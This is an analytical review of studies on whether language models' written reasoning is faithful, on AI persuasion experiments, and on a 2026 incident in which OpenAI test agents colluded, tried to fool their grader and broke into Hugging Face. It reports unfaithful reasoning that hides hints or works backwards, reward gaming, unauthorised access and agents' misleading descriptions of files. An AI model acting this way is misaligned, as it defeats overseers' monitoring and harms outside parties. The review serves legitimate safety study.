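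GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when the researchers gave it two equivalent sets of statements and asked about five further ones, it gave the same five answers for both sets in only 21% of cases. That score understates its consistency, because a single mismatch counted as failure. If mismatches were independent, 21% would mean that its answers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. That is still low for a puzzle with only three chairs, particularly as the researchers let GPT-4 reason in writing before answering. So GPT-4 could solve fully specified puzzles without having a dependable model of the arrangement.

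Work from 2026 suggests that large models often have a suitable representation but fail to apply it. Beckmann and colleagues cite Michael Lepori and colleagues, who found that language models can form a representation from information in the prompt but sometimes fail to use it when needed. Other failures come from facts about the physical world that are seldom written down. Keller and Eisenmann link the mistakes on the transparent-bag story to language models never having seen such a bag.

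Gurnee and colleagues made the closest equivalent of the Othello edit in a large commercial model. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude, which changed several of its answers consistently but not the language it wrote in.

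## Whether the written reasoning is how the answer was reached

A right answer does not show how a model reached it, so researchers had to look inside these networks. Models like DeepSeek-R1 seem to offer an easier way to find out, since they write out their steps before answering. When such a model checks a result and corrects it, the text looks like direct proof of reasoning.

A model's written reasoning is proof that it reasoned only if the written steps helped produce the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer. It can be unfaithful because it leaves out something that mattered or describes steps that never happened. A model may also need the written steps to reach an answer even when they explain that answer poorly.

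### 36 + 59

The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes in March 2025 also traced how it adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One group of features produced a rough estimate of the total, around 92. Another group responded only to the last digits and, because 6 + 9 = 15, promoted numbers ending in 5. The two groups together produced the answer, 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the network had not used it. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right. That training did not require its explanations to match the method it used.

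Other models may also add in ways that textbooks don't describe. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them using an algorithm they call "Clock".

Claude gave its false explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and might be more accurate, but the Anthropic researchers found that its accuracy varied from problem to problem. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the network did compute the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers' graph suggested that it had guessed. In another version of the problem, the user suggested a final answer, and Claude worked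 backwards to a cosine that would lead to it. Someone reading only the text could not have distinguished the real calculation from the guess or the cosine worked out backwards.

### Questions with a planted hint

Tracing a network's computations is slow, so most studies of faithfulness use a test that needs only the text. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they put a bias into the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

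Anthropic researchers applied the idea to reasoning-trained models in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

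More reinforcement learning that rewards right answers made the written reasoning only modestly more faithful, and then the improvement levelled off. A likely reason is that the reward depends only on the answer, so training improves the reasoning as long as that produces more right answers. Mentioning a hint does not make an answer more correct. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

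Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed doubtful cases to three other models.

| Hint | Times the answer switched | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to the second method |
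|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most in cases involving the professor's opinion. If a model writes that a professor favours B and then uses the chemistry to argue for B, a phrase search counts that as disclosure, but a judge may decide that the argument did not rest on the professor's opinion.

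Claude judged that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the hint 74.8% of the time, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests several reasons for the difference: the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which the same model mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These results vary too much for either 25% or 39% to be a reliable guide to how often a model's ordinary reasoning is unfaithful.

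The test can also overstate how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful. When a model is nearly undecided between answers, any added sentence may change its choice, and some of those changes will match the hint by chance. In those cases the hint's content had no influence to disclose, but Young's count still treats the reasoning as unfaithful. This could matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which had the lowest disclosure rate and switched the answer in only 11% of runs.

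People who see only the final answers would miss most disclosures of the hint. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this systematic suppression, although a final answer is normally a summary that leaves out most of the working anyway.

### Whether the text affects the answer

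Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as false. When a computation is spread across a whole network, any description of it in words has to leave most of it out.

Researchers took reasoning that had failed the hint test, mostly from small models, and replaced all of it with three dots. In many of their comparisons, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60% of the time. Where the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer without mentioning the hint. Further analysis suggested that a hint can act partly through the text, as when a model starts arguing for the professor's answer without naming the professor and then follows the argument. But in most cases the answer stayed the same without the text, so the text had not been necessary.

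Their other argument is weaker. When they sampled 16 responses per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once nearly 90% of the time, and they took this as a sign that a single response is merely incomplete. But if a model mentions the hint in just 13% of its responses, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Someone who reads one response would still miss the hint about seven times out of eight. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra responses hardly helped when the hint was a data tag.

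Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, found stronger evidence that the text affects answers. They gave one model's reasoning to other models, after using a separate model to remove any stated answer. On 100 medical calculations, sharing reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, and the models often gave the same wrong answer.

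GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of these problems right with no reasoning text, 43% with its own reasoning, and only 24% with the reasoning of a model less than a tenth its size. Its own text therefore did not improve its accuracy here, but a weaker model's text could still mislead it. Some of the agreement may be trivial, because a calculation missing only its last line almost gives away the answer.

### The "mirage" study

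Text that affects the answer could still imitate familiar examples. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this by training small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models learned two operations on short strings of letters. One replaced each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A, which turned APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, which turned APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem combined two operations, and the models had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

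The models solved every problem that used a combination they had seen in training. When Zhao and colleagues trained them on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, the models got the whole solution right 0.01% of the time. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters. Results improved quickly when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data was the new kind of problem. The researchers concluded that the apparent reasoning came from patterns in the training data and became "a brittle mirage" outside them.

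The paper also reports wrong steps followed by right answers, and treats this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. It happened when models trained to do two operations in one order were told to do them in the other. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN. The simplest explanation is that the models used the order they were trained on. If so, the written steps didn't match the instructions but accurately recorded what the models did. The models also sometimes wrote a correct first step and then a wrong answer, which would happen if they carried out the wrong second operation.

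In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that these tasks are computation rather than reasoning, because the solver never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. He also objects that the model, with about 600,000 weights, was too small. His third objection is that the study compares models with an ideal reasoner instead of with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields.

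The objection about size is much weaker now, because the current version of the study includes models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion weights and fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion, and it reports similar trends. The study doesn't compare the models with people, but someone who could do both operations would have little trouble combining them in a new way. Goedecke's strongest point is that the tasks leave no room for the backtracking that reasoning-trained models use on hard problems.

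A later experiment had much better results with new combinations. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model already trained on ordinary text, on five operations such as reversing a string. After training on chains of three operations, it solved 79.3% of chains of nine when it wrote out the steps, compared with 5.1% for a version trained to answer directly. The model could also use an operation in long chains after training on that operation only in isolation.

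The researchers prove that if R₁ to R_T measure the expected error at each of T steps, the error R on the whole problem satisfies

R ≤ c(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where c depends on how much text each step produces but not on the number of steps. A model can therefore solve an unfamiliar problem if it is accurate enough at each of the steps. This does not explain why Zhao's models failed at new combinations of familiar steps. One possibility is that with only two operations, they learned each pair as a separate routine, whereas Qwen's earlier training and more varied practice encouraged it to treat the operations separately.

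### Text as working memory

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, each written step also listed the current string and the remaining operations. When they left this information out, accuracy on chains of seven operations fell from 85.4% to 67.6%, so the model had been using its own text to keep track of the problem.

Levy and colleagues argue that the main function of reasoning text is to store what the model needs for its next step. They compare a model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to contain what the person needs to continue, but it does not have to explain the calculations behind each word.

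Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so the sixth is

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

A program that uses this rule needs the earlier numbers to calculate the next, but a reader can't tell from the list which rule the program used. Another program could write the same list using a formula that needs only the previous number, getting 42 by multiplying 14 by 3. A program could even add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. By analogy, Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might mean something different to the model than to a human reader.

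In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, models could use reasoning written by other models, which is evidence against the text being an entirely private code. The evidence is limited because at least three of the five models came from the Qwen family and might share some habits.

Levy and colleagues point out that people use notes to supplement their memory, but a model has only the text it writes. On long problems, that text is worth attention because it must contain some of the intermediate results. But Levy and colleagues go too far when they state as a general rule that the text is not a faithful explanation. Claude's square root is a counterexample, and in many cases in the hint tests, the text did disclose the hint.

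### What unfaithful text implies

Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but the network did combine two intermediate results to get the answer. A false explanation therefore does not rule out reasoning. It is also little evidence against understanding in the sense of mechanism, which depends on what happens inside the network. It counts more against understanding in the sense of consistency, because Claude could add the numbers but could not correctly explain how it did it.

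The cosine example and the hint tests are more damaging, because in those cases the written reasoning can be an argument for a conclusion the model reached another way. But they show this only for those particular answers. Even the five kinds of explicit hint from Young in the table switched the answer in only about a third of runs.

Convincing text does not prove that a model reasoned. Better evidence comes from changing or removing the written steps and seeing what happens to the answer. On this evidence, Floridi and colleagues are right that a model can imitate the look of an argument, but the written steps often help it reach the right answer. Qwen, for example, needed them to solve long problems.

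Written reasoning can help people monitor a model even when it is imperfect. Young cites the argument that it need not match the internal computation exactly, as long as it tends to reveal behaviour that matters for safety. But a lack of warning signs in the text does not show that a model is safe. Anthropic's July 2026 study found that concepts such as manipulation can be active inside Claude without appearing in its output.

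## From understanding to danger: persuasion and the pursuit of control

To justify his alarm, Hinton had to argue not only that AI systems understand, but also that they could manipulate people and would have a reason to seek control. He explained both points at the EmTech conference in May 2023, according to Coconote's transcript. He said a system much smarter than us would manipulate us as easily as a parent manages a two-year-old, who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise they can refuse both. Even if the system couldn't act directly, he added, it could get people to act for it.

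Hinton began his argument about control with evolution, which gave people goals they cannot easily turn off, such as avoiding pain and getting enough to eat. Machines did not evolve, so designers might be able to give them safe goals. But Hinton expected that someone would sooner or later let a system create its own sub-goals, and that these would soon include getting more control. He thought that versions of ChatGPT that call other copies of ChatGPT could almost do this already.

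### Whether danger requires understanding

Marcus thought a system could manipulate people without understanding Machiavelli, and that poor understanding could itself lead to a loss of control. In October 2023 Hinton said that AI systems might escape control by writing code to modify themselves. Marcus agreed, but added that they might also escape because "they don't really know what it is they are doing", since nobody could guarantee that their code would be sound. He was much more worried about people misusing AI than about machines wanting to take over, although he did not rule that out. He had already written in *AI risks, short-term and long*, in May 2023, that he and Hinton agreed the risk was serious despite their technical differences.

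Marcus is right about the deeper senses of understanding. To persuade someone in conversation, a system has to answer objections it has not met before, which takes understanding in the sense of performance. The system does not need consistent knowledge, because false claims can also persuade. A system that seeks control has to find actions that work, but it can do so while badly mistaken about why they are necessary. Hinton's "because they understand" holds if it refers to competence, which is what researchers have since measured.

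### What made models persuasive

*Artificial Influence* (2023) listed reasons why AI might become more persuasive than people. An AI could write many replies and choose the best, would never tire, and had no reputation to lose. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea of choosing among replies, along with several other ideas, on 76,977 UK adults.

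Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 language models told to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

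| Change to the model or its instructions | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
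| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The researchers also tried moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening. These techniques sound more like what a system might learn from novels, but both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information.

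Most of that information was accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. Automated checks, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

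The false claims were probably a by-product, because when the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The experiments support Hinton's prediction that models would be good at convincing people, but not his explanation that they would learn this from Machiavelli. A model that produces many claims without reliably telling true from false is closer to the chatbot Marcus described.

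### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled people. Participants discussed UK policies by text with a person or with a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

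| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of people. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

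When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points, so 25 fewer claims should have meant a loss of 7.5 points. The AI lost 4.2, which suggests that each further claim adds less. Because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, this comparison cannot show how much each mattered.

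The result also shows that the AI's advantage did not come from better arguments alone, although at human speed its arguments were as effective as those of coached elite debaters. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude raised the average gift by 21p compared with a neutral chat, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

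Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can persuade people by text better than skilled strangers can. Hinton's claim that a system could talk people out of switching it off is harder to test. An operator deciding whether to switch off a system would know it was an AI, might have been warned about it, and would have more at stake than a £1 bonus. It matters less here than in an election if the effect fades, though, because the operator has to be convinced only once. The experiments did not test whether a system would try to persuade anyone on its own initiative, since the researchers told the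 models what to argue for.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI systems pursuing something their developer had not asked for came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An agent is a model that can act over many steps, for example by running programs. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

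OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that they unintentionally made this impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI called highly persistent and did not plan to release.

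The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers to their exercises, but they expected the scoring program to check their method and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked.

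METR used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
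| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scoring program was the main motive for about 60% of them. These figures are approximate. METR did not have time to check them closely, and the classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. Written reasoning can also misrepresent why a model does something, but here the agents' actions fit their stated motive, since most of their joint work before the attack went into fooling the scoring program.

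OpenAI set the dates covered by METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, agreed on its questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that such terms limited the investigation's independence. METR received no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

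### Whether the agents were seeking control

Part of Hinton's prediction came true. The agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, because more access seemed useful for passing their test, which is how he said a sub-goal would arise. Some of what they sought had no specific purpose. They obtained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR could not tell how they used those rights, if at all. METR also reported that OpenAI had found agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that agents continued to break into OpenAI's systems after the period METR studied.

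But in this case the agents sought control for a narrow purpose. One leading agent pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the practice programs. It seemed to stop when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. The incident therefore supports the claim that a system may seek access it was never given when its task is blocked, but it is much weaker evidence that such a system would keep accumulating control once it had what it needed.

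There was also little sign of the manipulation Hinton feared. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a restricted data set to request access. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning tricking a person into giving access. A few agents did give misleading descriptions of malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face. The agents put more pressure on one another, urging those with little time left to risk failing their own exercises so that the rest could learn something.

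In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a "major warning shot." A reader suggested a simpler explanation: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do it. This explanation is close to Hinton's account of sub-goals but does not require a lasting desire for power.

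Poor engineering clearly contributed. OpenAI gave many agents impossible exercises on a system that let them find one another. It had paused some tests days earlier because agents had gained administrator access to the same system. Better preparation might well have prevented this attack.

These faults explain how the agents could attack Hugging Face better than they explain why the agents did it. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a person, but METR found none that tried. This behaviour counts against LeCun's expectation that suitable objectives would be relatively easy to build in. It also only partly fits Marcus's warning about systems that don't know what they are doing. The agents were wrong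 about how OpenAI would score them, but they recognised that they were breaking the rules.

A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some situations, which could explain why they followed one another's requests so readily. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. If so, bad engineering and intent are not entirely separate explanations, because the engineering would have produced the agents' goals.

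Hinton extended his argument at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, where he said that intelligent agents would soon develop two sub-goals, to stay alive and to gain more control. He suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child, since he doubted that people could keep a more intelligent system submissive.

The July agents offer little support for the idea that they would try to stay alive. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and agents that were running out of time passed their notes to others. This is only weak evidence against Hinton, because an agent whose run ends loses much less than a person who dies. As he pointed out in 2023, a digital system survives the loss of its hardware as long as someone keeps its weights.
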